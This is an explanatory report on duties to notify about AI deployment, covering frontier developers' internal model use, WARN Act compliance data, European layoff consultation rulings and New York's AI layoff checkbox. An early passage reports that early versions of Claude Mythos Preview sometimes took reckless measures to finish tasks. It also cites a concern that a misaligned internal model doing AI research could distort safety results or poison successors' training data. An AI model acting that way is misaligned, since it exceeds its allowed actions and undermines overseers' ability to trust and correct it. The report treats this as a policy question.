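# Mandatory notification of AI deployment inside organisations

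## What is a duty to notify, and when is a notice useful?

A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a named recipient about a decision or activity, whether or not the recipient can stop it. Labour law has used such duties for decades. American employers must warn workers before they close a large plant, and in several European countries employers must inform the works council, which employees elect, before they bring in certain new technology. More recent laws require some organisations to write an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured account of an automated system's likely effects. In 2025 California and New York enacted laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report on their own use of those models.

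AI deployment inside organisations therefore covers two situations with little in common. Workplace deployment is an organisation's use of an AI system in its own operations, by its staff or to manage them. For example, an insurer might use software that scores call-centre staff on every conversation and sends the scores to their managers. Internal use is a frontier developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models the public cannot access. For example, Anthropic, an American frontier developer, gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public document on the model's abilities and safety tests, is dated April 7, six weeks later.

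Before giving staff access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic held its first 24-hour internal review of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The company wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. It later decided against general release, largely because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. By then staff were using the model "quite broadly", according to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, often with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a task.

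The insurer's software could cause someone to lose a job unfairly, but it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) sets off-the-shelf tools aside for roughly that reason. A frontier developer's own model may be able to change company code and start training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could distort safety results or poison the training data of its successors. The insurer's staff therefore need notice of its software, while a public authority with technical expertise probably needs notice of the developer's model.

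Outsiders see little of either. The vendor may advertise the scoring software, but people outside the insurer have no easy way to learn that the company uses it, or how. Staff may notice that something is grading them without learning what it measures. The contrast between released and unreleased is sharper for frontier models. Once a model is on the market, users report faults, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces no such signals, so information leaves the company only when the company chooses. This is slightly overstated, since employees can blow the whistle. The paper contrasts internal AI use with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing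 begins.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues define it by task, and include any model its developer uses to do AI research, generate training data or maintain core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. The second definition seems the better basis for a notification duty, because under the first the duty would lapse on the day of release, even if the model went on training its successor.

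### Notice and its neighbours

A bare notice is a one-way message, and the recipient has no legal duty to act on it. Consultation adds a right of reply. The employer must present the plan to workers' representatives while it can still change, and must consider their answer. Some works councils also have a right of co-determination, which means they can withhold agreement and the employer must then negotiate or go to arbitration.

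A duty to assess requires an organisation to find something out and write it down. The organisation doesn't have to show the result to anyone outside unless a separate duty requires it to file or publish it. Where approval is required, the action is unlawful until an authority consents, as with a new medicine. Incident reporting starts only after something has gone wrong. Kwon and Casper give the deadline as 15 days under California's law and 72 hours under New York's.

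Actual laws mix these. California's internal-use summary, which large frontier developers periodically send to a state authority in confidence, is a notice about an assessment. Sending it promptly will not help if the assessment was done badly.

### The six parts of a notification duty

A notification duty has six parts: trigger, timing, content, recipient, checking and consequence. The American plant-closure law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 (WARN), is a clear example. The last column is drawn from the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Plant Closings and Layoffs to Reduce Community Disruptions*.

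| Part | What it settles | Under WARN |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event, date or threshold that makes a notice due | An employer with at least 100 workers plans a shutdown that costs 50 or more jobs within 30 days, or a mass layoff above a set size |
| Timing | How long before or after the event the notice must arrive | 60 days before |
| Content | The facts the sender must give | The law sets no format |
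| Recipient | Who must receive the notice | Affected workers and the local community |
| Checking | Who can discover that a notice is false, incomplete or missing | No federal agency has a mandate to investigate; workers, their representatives and local governments can sue |
| Consequence | What follows for a sender who fails to notify, and for the action itself | Up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, plus civil penalties of up to $500 a day; the closure may go ahead |

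A duty to notify can carry two consequences, a penalty for failing to notify and a standstill period after notice, during which the notified action may not go ahead. A law may have a heavy penalty but no standstill period, so the sender can act as soon as it sends the notice. The trigger matters just as much, since an event outside it produces no notice at all. WARN excuses employers in several situations, including business circumstances they could not foresee. A trigger is harder to define for a model that its developer keeps retraining and connecting to new tools, because these changes, unlike a shutdown, have no single obvious date.

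### When information changes behaviour

The best-known theory of mandatory disclosure comes from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. They study "targeted transparency", in which government compels organisations to disclose standardised facts in order to reduce a specific risk or improve a service. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes this as a cycle of six steps, which stops if any step fails: a rule comes into force, the organisation produces new information, users take it in, they act on it, the organisation notices their response, and it changes its practice.

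Fung and colleagues argue that users act on information if it helps them towards something they already want, if it reaches them in a usable form when and where they make a decision, and if they understand it. The organisation must then have a reason to care how they respond. Users can also respond in ways that don't serve the policy's aim. American food labels were meant to reduce heart disease and cancer, but a shopper might use them to pick biscuits that are low in calories and high in saturated fat. Fung and colleagues would say the label had an effect, because it changed what the shopper bought, but was not effective, because the change didn't serve the label's purpose.

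They rated eight American disclosure systems on this basis and found mortgage lending disclosure highly effective. Banks must disclose their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood, and local groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate with them. Regulators also considered the figures when a bank asked them to approve a merger, and banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. The people who read the data had a use for it, and at certain times the bank needed something from them.

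Workplace chemical hazards are a less encouraging comparison, but a closer one for the insurer's staff. Employers must give workers data sheets on dangerous substances. In the studies the researchers reviewed, workers understood only around 60 percent of the information, and many had little power to change their conditions or leave. Every documented case in which training and disclosure had an impact came from a unionised workplace, where a union could interpret the sheets. Yet in one survey, 30 percent of employers had switched to safer chemicals. The researchers rated WARN ineffective and the chemical system moderately effective, though its success came more from employers and chemical producers than from the workers it was meant to inform.

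A duty to notify can influence the organisations it covers before anyone reads a notice. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw any figures, apparently because they expected the figures to be badly received.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than the neat cycle suggests. The same researchers judged both how far information had entered people's decisions and how effective each system was, and they chose mature systems with strong public mandates. Still, the pattern held in their wider study of eighteen policies, *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), which found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

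A theory of public disclosure may not apply to a confidential report that only one authority reads. The pollution figures give some reason to think it does. Home buyers and job seekers mostly ignored them, while federal regulators, who had wanted stricter rules for years and lacked reliable data, quickly put them to use. But Fung and colleagues also describe an older style of regulation in which information made "a one-way trip to Washington or state capitals" and mostly stayed in the files. Customers and journalists don't see a confidential report, so it is useful only if the authority can read it and act on it.

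In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) advise governments to use tools other than disclosure when no agreed measures exist, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. The lack of agreed measures is a concern for internal AI use. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report scores on two standard tests of research and coding ability, but concede that the most capable models may be close to the top of the scale.

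### How firms comply on paper

Fung and his co-authors recognise that disclosers game the rules. For example, some manufacturers reduced their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it. Fung and his co-authors say less about how ordinary compliance work, often done in good faith, can reduce a duty to a formality. The sociologist Lauren Edelman addresses that problem in *Working Law* (2016), which examines why inequality persisted in American workplaces half a century after the Civil Rights Act.

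Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, sets out Edelman's answer as a sequence. First, a legislature passes a law that has a vague central term or requires procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers inside firms decide what the law means in practice, and tend to focus on reducing the risk of lawsuits. They create policies, training courses and complaints offices that the firm can point to. The firm's own staff then interpret the law as they handle employees' grievances through these structures. Finally, judges begin to mention the structures, later count them as evidence, and may eventually accept their mere existence as proof that the firm complied. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the regulated firms end up supplying the meaning of the law. In 1998, for instance, the US Supreme Court allowed employers a defence in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable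 care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures on offer.

Waldman finds the same sequence under way in privacy law. European law requires a written assessment before some risky uses of personal data, covering the risks to the people whose data it is. A company that wants mainly to protect itself can treat the assessment as a convenient paper trail. One company lawyer told Waldman that many programmes he had seen dealt with "organizational risks, like the risk of a fine or lawsuits". The interviews covered a small group of professionals at two industry conferences, and the rest of the evidence is largely trade literature and product material. This is enough to show that companies use assessments to protect themselves, but not how often they do so.

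*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay that applies Edelman's work to financial regulation, lists three conditions that favour it: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries between the rule and the firm. Reporting on internal use plausibly meets all three. The new state laws leave key terms undefined, there is no agreed measure of how safe a developer's internal use is, and compliance staff are likely to draft the reports.

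Making a rule more precise about procedure makes things worse if software can generate the required records. The information the rule requires probably matters more. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers state how long their models run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A developer could lie about either, but could not easily use a template to answer.

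*Political Economy and Working Law (2019)*, a reply to Edelman, objects that absorbing law into management routines does not always harm the law's purpose. Fung and colleagues give a reason it might help: safety or environmental officers can use a disclosure requirement to win support for changes they had urged without success. A safety team at a frontier developer could do the same with a report that executives must sign.

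### The test

The two bodies of work lead to one test for any notification regime, which is whether the recipient learned something new in time and whether anything changed. A duty is a formality if firms ignore it, or if they comply but the recipient learns nothing new and acts no differently.

A notice is useful only if it tells the recipient something new. A closure letter adds nothing for workers who read the news in last week's paper. The notice must also arrive while the recipient can still influence some decision, which may be well after the event, and it must lead the sender or the recipient to act differently in a way that serves the purpose of the law.

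That last part is the hardest to observe. If a developer drops a risky plan because it would have to report it, there is no notice to count. When the danger is rare and catastrophic, honest reports may require no action for years. In such cases, evaluators have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the authority asked follow-up questions or employs anyone able to ask them.

If the Mythos document had been a notice to a regulator, it would have done well on the first part, because it describes misbehaviour by early versions that few outsiders could have known about (some government bodies had tested the model themselves). It would have come six weeks too late for anyone who thought a 24-hour review was too short before staff got access. But it would have come in time for the safeguards on later models, which Anthropic expects the findings to inform.

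## What have plant-closure notice laws achieved?

The WARN Act has required American employers to give notice of large closures and layoffs since February 1989, with mixed results. Most large layoffs fall outside the Act, and federal auditors found that more than half of the employers who seemed to owe a notice had not filed one. Yet the law probably doubled the share of laid-off workers who get a month's written warning, and economists have found a use for the filings that had little to do with the law's purpose. European law also requires consultation and a standstill period, and in April 2026 Germany's highest labour court ruled that a dismissal has no effect if the notice was filed too early.

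### How the WARN Act works

Congress had debated stronger measures since the late 1970s, including limits on an employer's right to close a major plant. In 1988 it settled for requiring advance notice, according to the Transparency Policy Project. President Reagan opposed the bill but let it become law without his signature.

The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains the conditions on the law's thresholds of 100 workers and 50 lost jobs. Anyone who averages under 20 hours a week, or has worked for the employer for less than six of the past twelve months, does not count towards the 100. The job losses must all be at a single site. If that site is staying open, the employer owes notice only if it cuts at least 500 jobs there, or at least 50 that make up a third or more of the site's workforce. Layoffs of six months or less do not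 count. Several small rounds within 90 days count as one, unless the employer can show that each had its own cause.

Employers must send written notice to the affected workers or their union, the state's dislocated worker unit (the office that helps people who have lost their jobs), and the head of the local government. They must say what they plan to do, whether it is permanent, when the first job losses will occur, and whom to contact. They don't have to give a reason, although New York's form now includes a question about AI.

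Three exceptions allow less than the usual 60 days' notice. A company that is trying to raise money or win business may hold back news of a closure if it honestly believes the news would scare off the lender or customer. An employer may also give less notice when the closure is caused by a natural disaster or by something it could not reasonably foresee, such as the sudden loss of a major contract. In each case the employer must still give as much notice as it can and briefly explain the delay.

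An employer that gives too little notice owes its workers back pay, reduced for each day of notice it did give. It can avoid the daily fine by paying the workers in full within three weeks. The Department of Labor writes the regulations and answers questions, but enforcement depends on lawsuits in federal court, and the court cannot stop the closure.

A large layoff can fall just outside the law. *Dislocated Workers*, Linda Morra's 1993 Senate testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a manufacturer that laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers. The company did not have to give notice because 475 was below both 500 and a third of its workforce (567). It would have had to notify everyone it laid off if it had cut 25 more jobs, or if the same 475 people had worked at a plant of 1,400, where they would have been just over a third of the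 workforce.

### How many employers give notice

Employers send their notices to the states, so no federal office knows how many notices exist or how many were required but never sent. GAO had to measure compliance by matching lists of closures and layoffs against the notices in state files.

GAO's first analysis, for 1990, started with 1,412 layoffs of 50 or more workers in 11 states. GAO set aside 762 because the employer was too small or of unknown size, or because the layoff was seasonal. Employers did not have to give notice for 415 (64 percent) of the remaining 650. A summary of the full report, GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993), attributes the whole 64 percent to the one-third rule. Morra's testimony gives a more exact breakdown, in which the rule excluded 317 layoffs, about 49 percent of the 650, and other exemptions excluded 98.

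Closures rarely fall outside the law in this way, so GAO used them to test compliance. It found 149 that appeared to require notice, and in 54 percent of them the employer had filed nothing with the state. The notices that employers did file were often late. In a national sample of 397, more than half reached the state office less than 60 days before the jobs ended, and 20 arrived afterward. Some employers on GAO's list of closures may have had an exemption that the data did not show, but GAO could not contact them because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had promised them confidentiality.

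The follow-up, GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), compared closures and layoffs in 2001 with notices from every state.

| Events in 2001 | Mass layoffs | Plant closures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 7,097 | 1,253 | 8,350 |
| Appeared to require notice | 948 (13%) | 1,026 (82%) | 1,974 (24%) |
| Share of those with a notice | 26% | 46% | 36% |

Only 717 of the 8,350 events, about 9 percent, both required a notice and had one. That figure understates how many workers got a warning, because employers filed 5,349 notices that year, many of them for events the law did not cover. Some state offices sent help anyway. About two-thirds of the notices gave the full 60 days, and around 90 percent contained everything the regulations required.

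Early observers had been more optimistic. *Why WARN?*, a 1990 article by the labour economists Ehrenberg and Jakubson, judged that compliance appeared high after the law's first year. They had spoken to state and federal officials, who knew of very few lawsuits. But no agency was looking for violations, so the lack of lawsuits was weak evidence of compliance. A regulator that receives reports on internal AI use could make the same mistake if it treats a lack of complaints as evidence that organisations are complying.

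Ehrenberg and Jakubson were right that the law reached few people. In the law's first 11 months, employers in New York State sent notices covering 22,822 workers, while 490,889 people there began to draw unemployment benefits.

Workers' accounts give a better picture of the law. *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in 2024, draws on survey answers from about 45,000 people who had lost their jobs. About 9 percent of those who lost jobs in 1990–1991 had received at least 30 days' written notice. The share rose to about 20 percent in 1992–1993 and stayed near that level until the data ended in 2022. The rise came at the same time in every region, which points to a federal cause. An earlier study by John Addison and McKinley Blackburn found little effect, but its data stopped in 1991.

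The Cleveland economists suspect that employers needed time to learn about the law and to see that workers would sue. This is plausible, since the number of lawsuits began to rise in 1991. It fits less well with GAO's finding that 46 percent of covered closures had a notice in 1990 and the same share did in 2001. But GAO counted filings for events above a threshold, while the survey counts anyone who remembers receiving a letter, whatever the size of the employer. GAO's 1990 figure also rests on only 149 closures.

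State laws also suggest that it may be easier to get longer notice from employers who already comply than to get any notice from others. Some states extended the duty to smaller employers or smaller layoffs, and the Cleveland Fed economists could find no resulting rise in the share of workers who got notice, though they point out that these extensions were modest. New York lengthened the notice period from 60 to 90 days in 2009, and the median notice there soon rose from about 60 days to about 90.

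### Why an employer might not file

The remedy gives some employers little reason to obey. An employer who complies pays 60 days' wages and gets 60 days' work in return, while one who ignores the law loses the work but has to pay the wages only if someone sues. If the plant has little left to do, ignoring the law may be worth the risk. Most federal appeals courts that have ruled on the question also count only working days when calculating the award, which cuts the maximum from 60 days' pay to about 42.

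Few people sued at first, and GAO knew of only 66 lawsuits by December 1992. Lawyers told GAO that workers worried about the expense, and that it was hard to judge whether a case had merit without knowing what had happened inside the company. Local officials worried that suing an employer would make their town look hostile to business. GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the Department of Labor power to enforce the law, but has since recorded the suggestion as "Closed – Not Implemented".

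Employers can also lawfully avoid giving notice. Some offer pay in place of the 60 days. Others ask workers to sign away their right to notice, sometimes in return for severance pay. Workers may be content with either arrangement, but the state office loses the time it needs to arrange help before they leave. Lawyers for both employers and workers told GAO that some employers manipulate the numbers, or spread layoffs out so that no 90-day period reaches the threshold.

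Other employers are confused about whether they must give notice. The 36 state offices able to give an estimate reported thousands of enquiries a year, and some employers seem to file just to be safe. In Pennsylvania, Ehrenberg and Jakubson found that 50 of the first 167 notices came from employers who did not have to send one. An unclear threshold can therefore lead to too many notices as well as too few.

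### Does notice help the people who get it?

Before WARN, few workers had much formal warning. In a January 1988 survey of people who had lost long-held jobs, 58 percent said they had received notice or had expected the layoff. Only 20 percent had received written notice, and 7 percent had received it two months or more ahead.

Several economists, including Ehrenberg and Jakubson, used earlier rounds of this survey to compare workers who had notice with workers who did not. Those with notice were more likely to go straight into another job. If they did become unemployed, notice did not shorten the spell, and it mostly made no difference to their later pay. The benefit seems to come from searching for a job while still employed.

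These studies have a serious weakness because the earlier survey rounds asked people whether they had received notice "or expected a layoff", which grouped those who got a letter with those who had only seen orders fall. When researchers used the 1988 data to isolate written notice, the effect was smaller. Ehrenberg and Jakubson concluded that written notice matters only if workers learn something new about their prospects from it. All the American data also came from before WARN, when most notice was voluntary, and employers who choose to warn their staff may differ from those who would do so only if the law required it.

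If a town has a limited number of vacancies, a notified worker who starts looking early may take a job that someone else would have found. A study of plant closings in Maine offers some evidence against this. Where employers had volunteered at least a month's notice, local unemployment rose less in the month of the closure. But the local labour force also shrank more, so some workers may have moved away or stopped looking. Ehrenberg and Jakubson add that a legal duty could be fair even if notice only changes who gets the jobs, because well-paid union members were probably more likely to get voluntary notice and the duty gives everyone else the same head start.

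More recent work from Sweden strengthens the case for notice. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues found in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (2024) that longer notice improved workers' later employment, because people search more effectively while they still have a job. Larger severance payments delayed the next job and did not raise wages. This counts against treating pay in place of notice as an equal substitute, although Swedish and American employment rules differ.

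### What employers feared

Opponents of WARN argued that notice would make it harder to move capital to where it was most productive, and that customers, suppliers and banks would abandon a company once they heard it was closing a plant. They also argued that the law would discourage firms from creating jobs, because it would raise the cost of cutting them. Some of these fears shaped the law, which makes an exception for companies seeking finance because a public notice could prevent a deal that would have saved the plant.

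Ehrenberg and Jakubson reply that an employer does not bear the full cost of a mass layoff. Its unemployment insurance contributions rise by less than the benefits its former workers receive, and the town must pay for more social services while its tax revenue falls. A notice duty that makes closures slightly more expensive corrects part of that imbalance. They found only one study of the wider effects, a comparison of 23 countries. It offered weak evidence that notice laws were associated with a larger share of people in work but shorter average hours, perhaps because employers turned to part-time staff whom the laws did not cover.

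Employers also expected notified staff to leave early, work less hard or even commit sabotage, and they were partly right. About 29 percent of the employers who answered GAO's first survey said productivity fell after they gave notice, and Cederlöf and colleagues also found a drop among notified workers in Sweden. In GAO's later interviews, 17 of 23 employers had seen some staff resign early, but only two called it a hardship. Two had experienced sabotage. The Swedish researchers concluded that the gains from better job matches seemed to outweigh the lost production.

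The paperwork was a minor cost for most employers that gave notice. In GAO's first survey, 61 percent of them put the cost of giving notice at under $500. The survey figure excludes employers that did not give notice, who may have been the ones expecting the most trouble from it.

In the 1988 survey, nine in ten displaced workers had not received two months' written warning, at a time when notice was mostly voluntary. This is the best answer to critics of WARN, who objected mainly to compulsion because a good employer could warn its staff without a law.

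### Who else uses the filings

Congress intended the notices for the state offices. Once a notice arrives, the office can send staff to the workplace to explain job services and training while the workers are still there, since they are much harder to find after they leave. About 47 percent of the employers in GAO's first survey believed that the notice had helped their workers find new jobs sooner, though an employer's belief is weak evidence of that.

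The notices can also improve economic forecasts, although the law did not list forecasters as recipients. Many states publish the notices, which include dates and expected job losses, so researchers can add them up. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2022) draws on about 75,000 notices from 33 states. When the number of workers covered by notices rose, claims for unemployment benefits tended to rise afterwards, most strongly within two months, as expected under a 60-day rule. Adding the notices to a standard model also improved forecasts of the national unemployment rate more than two months ahead for the period from 2008 to 2019.

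The notices cover only about 1.5 percent of private-sector layoffs, but their number rises and falls with the total. Each month's figures are ready about two weeks after the month ends, while a comparable official survey takes two months. Investors now follow the notices too. *WARN data points to a coming rise in unemployment* (2025), a chart from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, uses the Cleveland researchers' index.

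The notices give the least warning in a sudden crisis. Before 2020, almost two-thirds of those in Krolikowski and Lunsford's data gave between 40 and 80 days' warning. During 2020 and 2021, the vast majority gave almost no warning, and many employers cited the exception for unforeseeable circumstances.

### Consultation, notice and standstill in Europe

The European Union's Collective Redundancies Directive (98/59/EC) makes notice one step in a longer procedure. An employer considering large-scale dismissals must consult the workers' representatives in good time, aiming to agree on how to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number or soften their effects. It must tell the representatives in writing its reasons, the numbers and types of job affected, the timetable and the proposed selection criteria. It then notifies a public authority and reports on the consultation. The dismissals cannot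 take effect until at least 30 days after this notification, unless national law lets the authority shorten the wait. The authority must use that time to look for solutions to the problems the dismissals will cause, but the directive does not let it veto them.

The thresholds are also much lower than in America. Countries may choose between two counting methods. Under one, 30 dismissals in 30 days meet the threshold at any site with 300 or more workers. The manufacturer that laid off 475 people without notice would have had more than fifteen times the required number.

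A German airline's insolvency led the courts to decide what happens when an employer takes these steps in the wrong order. Luftfahrtgesellschaft Walter had about 348 employees. On 15 June 2020 it began consulting the captains' staff committee, whose role here was like a works council's. On 30 June it decided to close. The next day a court opened insolvency proceedings, and the administrator immediately notified the employment agency of the planned dismissals. Consultation with the captains ended only later, with an agreement dated 15 and 20 July. On 29 July the administrator dismissed a captain who had worked there since 2012, and she sued.

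Two lower courts ruled against the captain, but on 1 April 2026 the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's Federal Labour Court, ruled in her favour (*6 AZR 152/22*). The court reasoned that a notice has to report on the consultation, so the employer must finish consulting before it files. A notice filed earlier is invalid and does not start the standstill period. Because dismissals can take effect only when that period ends, the captain's dismissal had no effect, and no later filing could repair it.

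The judges were applying two decisions that the Court of Justice of the European Union issued on 30 October 2025. In one, *Case C-134/24, Tomann* (2025), the court held that an employer who dismisses someone without notifying the authority cannot correct the omission by filing afterwards and waiting out the 30 days.

The German judges had wanted a milder rule, arguing that a missing or faulty notice to an agency should not undo an employer's decision to end an individual contract, and that voiding the dismissal was out of proportion to the fault. The facts in the CJEU's *Case C‑402/24, Sewel* (2025), which concerned the same captain, gave them some support. The administrator's notice merely mentioned that consultation had begun and would continue, and the agency acknowledged receipt and did not object. The German judges asked whether the agency's silence meant that it had all the information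 it needed, and the CJEU said no, according to *No relief for collective redundancies* by the law firm Buse.

That answer makes sense if the aim is to protect the procedure. An agency that stays silent may be satisfied, or may not have read the notice, and a court can't easily tell which. But the strict rule puts pressure only on the employer and gives the agency no new reason to use the 30 days well.

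The cost to an employer can be considerable, though not necessarily ruinous, because it must keep paying the worker until it has dismissed them properly. In a companion case decided the same day, the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *6 AZR 157/22* (2026), the administrator of a small insolvent company had filed no notice. The worker's job should have ended on 31 March 2021, but because of the missing notice it lasted four more months, until a second dismissal ended it on 31 July.

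German workers, like American ones, have to go to court themselves, and they have only three weeks to do it. The main difference is that a German worker who wins can keep the job until the employer repeats the procedure correctly, while an American can recover at most 60 days' pay.

The April rulings left open whether every small mistake would have the same result, and in June 2026 the court decided that it would not. According to the National Law Review's *Minor Errors in German Mass Layoff Notices Do Not Automatically Invalidate Terminations* (2026), an employer that slightly overstates the number of planned dismissals does not automatically lose the benefit of its notice, because courts should generally look to the purpose of the procedure. An agency can still plan its help if the number is slightly too high, but it cannot learn the outcome of a consultation that is still going on.

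## Can layoff notices show when AI replaces workers?

So far, layoff notices cannot show when AI replaces workers. New York State added a question about automation to its WARN form in March 2025. By February 2026, the state had received more than 750 notices, and none listed AI as a reason. Over roughly the same period, employers across the country publicly blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts.

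### New York's checkbox

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in her January 2025 State of the State address. She wanted data on how technology was affecting workers, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. The new question took effect that March. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) described New York as the first state to ask it.

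National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) says that an employer filing a notice must now indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and that the state asks employers that tick the box to name the technology. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* instead describes AI as one option in a list of reasons. The difference matters because an employer that thinks it must pick a single reason will probably leave AI out if AI was only one of several reasons.

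The 750 notices came from 162 employers and covered nearly 28,300 workers. National Law Review found in May 2026 that no employer had yet answered yes to the question about AI. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, repeated the finding on December 3 but gave no new count, so it is well supported only up to the spring.

Employers are more willing to cite AI in public announcements than in layoff notices. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find work, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. In November, insurers and makers of consumer products cited AI, as did technology companies.

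The 2025 figure is the fairer comparison, since most of New York's count falls in that year. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reports that employers announced about 1.1 million cuts between January and October 2025, and puts AI's share at around 5 percent. At that rate, New York's notices would have linked AI to roughly 1,400 workers. This estimate is rough because a few large companies could account for much of the national figure without having cut many jobs in New York.

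A company's account can also change with its audience. In early 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said that new technology, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. For example, she said, salespeople could now put together proposals without asking pricing experts for help. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers (Fortune, 2024). Both statements are defensible if "replacing" means that software takes over a whole job, because UPS may need fewer pricing experts even though no program does everything they did.

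### Why has nobody ticked the box?

The simplest explanation is that AI did not cause these layoffs. The employers gave ordinary reasons, such as economic conditions, a lost contract, bankruptcy or relocation. National figures are consistent with this: announced job cuts from January to October 2026 were 44 percent lower than a year earlier, and unemployment in October was 4.1 percent. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports the view of Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, that mass replacement of workers does not show up in the data. It also notes that Challenger counts the reasons employers state and does not establish what drove each cut. If Magrini is right, the public announcements may be misleading, rather than the notices, perhaps because investors would rather hear about AI than weak sales.

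The zero is good evidence against mass replacement, but much weaker evidence that AI played no part in any of the 750 notices. The box also covers every other kind of automation, including warehouse machinery and self-service tills. Employers were automating jobs long before chatbots, so it would be surprising if automation had contributed to none of New York's large layoffs in a year. The zero therefore seems to be at least partly due to employers not reporting automation.

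Some of that failure may come from honest confusion. A company might lose a client, buy software that handles routine enquiries and then close a department. National Law Review notes that employers may not know whether to report any contributing cause or only a sole cause, or whether their software counts as "technological innovation or automation". They may also not know whether they have to answer. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) treats the question as compulsory, but the legislature never wrote it into the WARN statute. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". But confusion should produce errors in both directions, so some of the 162 employers might have been expected to read the question broadly and tick the box to be safe.

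Companies' reluctance to report AI's role in layoffs explains why the errors are all under-reporting. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned of this reluctance before the question took effect. The first company to tick the box would almost certainly make the news, while an outsider would struggle to contradict a company that left it blank. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the many employers who openly blame AI for layoffs, but they may not be the ones leaving the box blank. It may also be easier to mention AI in an announcement, where the company chooses its own words, than to name a particular product in a government filing that a dismissed worker's lawyer could quote.

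AI could also be reducing employment in ways that layoff notices don't record. *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women* (LaMantia, 2026) reports that Molly Kinder, who co-chairs Hochul's commission on the future of work, expects that office jobs could disappear one or two at a time, rather than all at once as when a factory closes. An employer that loses two bookkeepers a year and replaces neither will never reach a WARN threshold. This would explain why there are few AI layoffs to report, but not why the employers that did file all gave the same answer.

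Most of the result is probably because AI replaced workers in fairly few layoffs, employers are reluctant to report those cases, and the question they are asked is vague. The evidence does not show how few such layoffs there were.

### How to find out

New York's labour department knows which companies filed layoff notices, so it could compare each notice with what the company told investors around the same time. If a company credited AI with savings in the department it was closing, it would struggle to defend leaving the automation box on its notice blank. The labour department could also check job advertisements, because an employer that hires for the same roles a few months later, in New York or abroad, has not replaced those workers with software.

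The department could also interview employers in confidence. If managers privately admitted a role for AI that they had left off the form, that would suggest they feared publicity or lawsuits. To test whether the form's wording confuses employers, the department could ask half of them whether automation was the main reason for the layoffs and the other half whether it played any part. A large gap would mean that the first wording misses layoffs in which automation was one of several causes.

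Layoff notices would not show jobs that employers stop filling. Researchers would need payroll and vacancy records to compare hiring in occupations where AI can do much of the work with hiring in those where it can't.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 951 on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, the law will require employers in the state to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. If companies with offices in both states report AI-related layoffs in California but leave the box blank in New York, that would suggest that doubt about whether New York's question is compulsory is a large part of the problem.

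### Laws and bills that go further

Other governments have not waited for New York's results to improve. These are the main measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Who reports | When | What they report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 | Employers that the state's WARN law already covers | 60 days before the event | Whether AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination | In force from July 2027 |
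| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers filing WARN notices | With the notice | Whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | Every year | Jobs and hours lost or gained through AI, positions left unfilled, human oversight and risk controls | Passed by the legislature in June 2026; awaiting the governor's decision in September |
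| New York automation displacement protection bill | Employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state | Before the displacement | The tasks to be automated and the supplier of the AI system | Introduced in 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private companies | Every quarter | Layoffs, hires, unfilled positions and retraining due to AI | Introduced in both chambers; not enacted |

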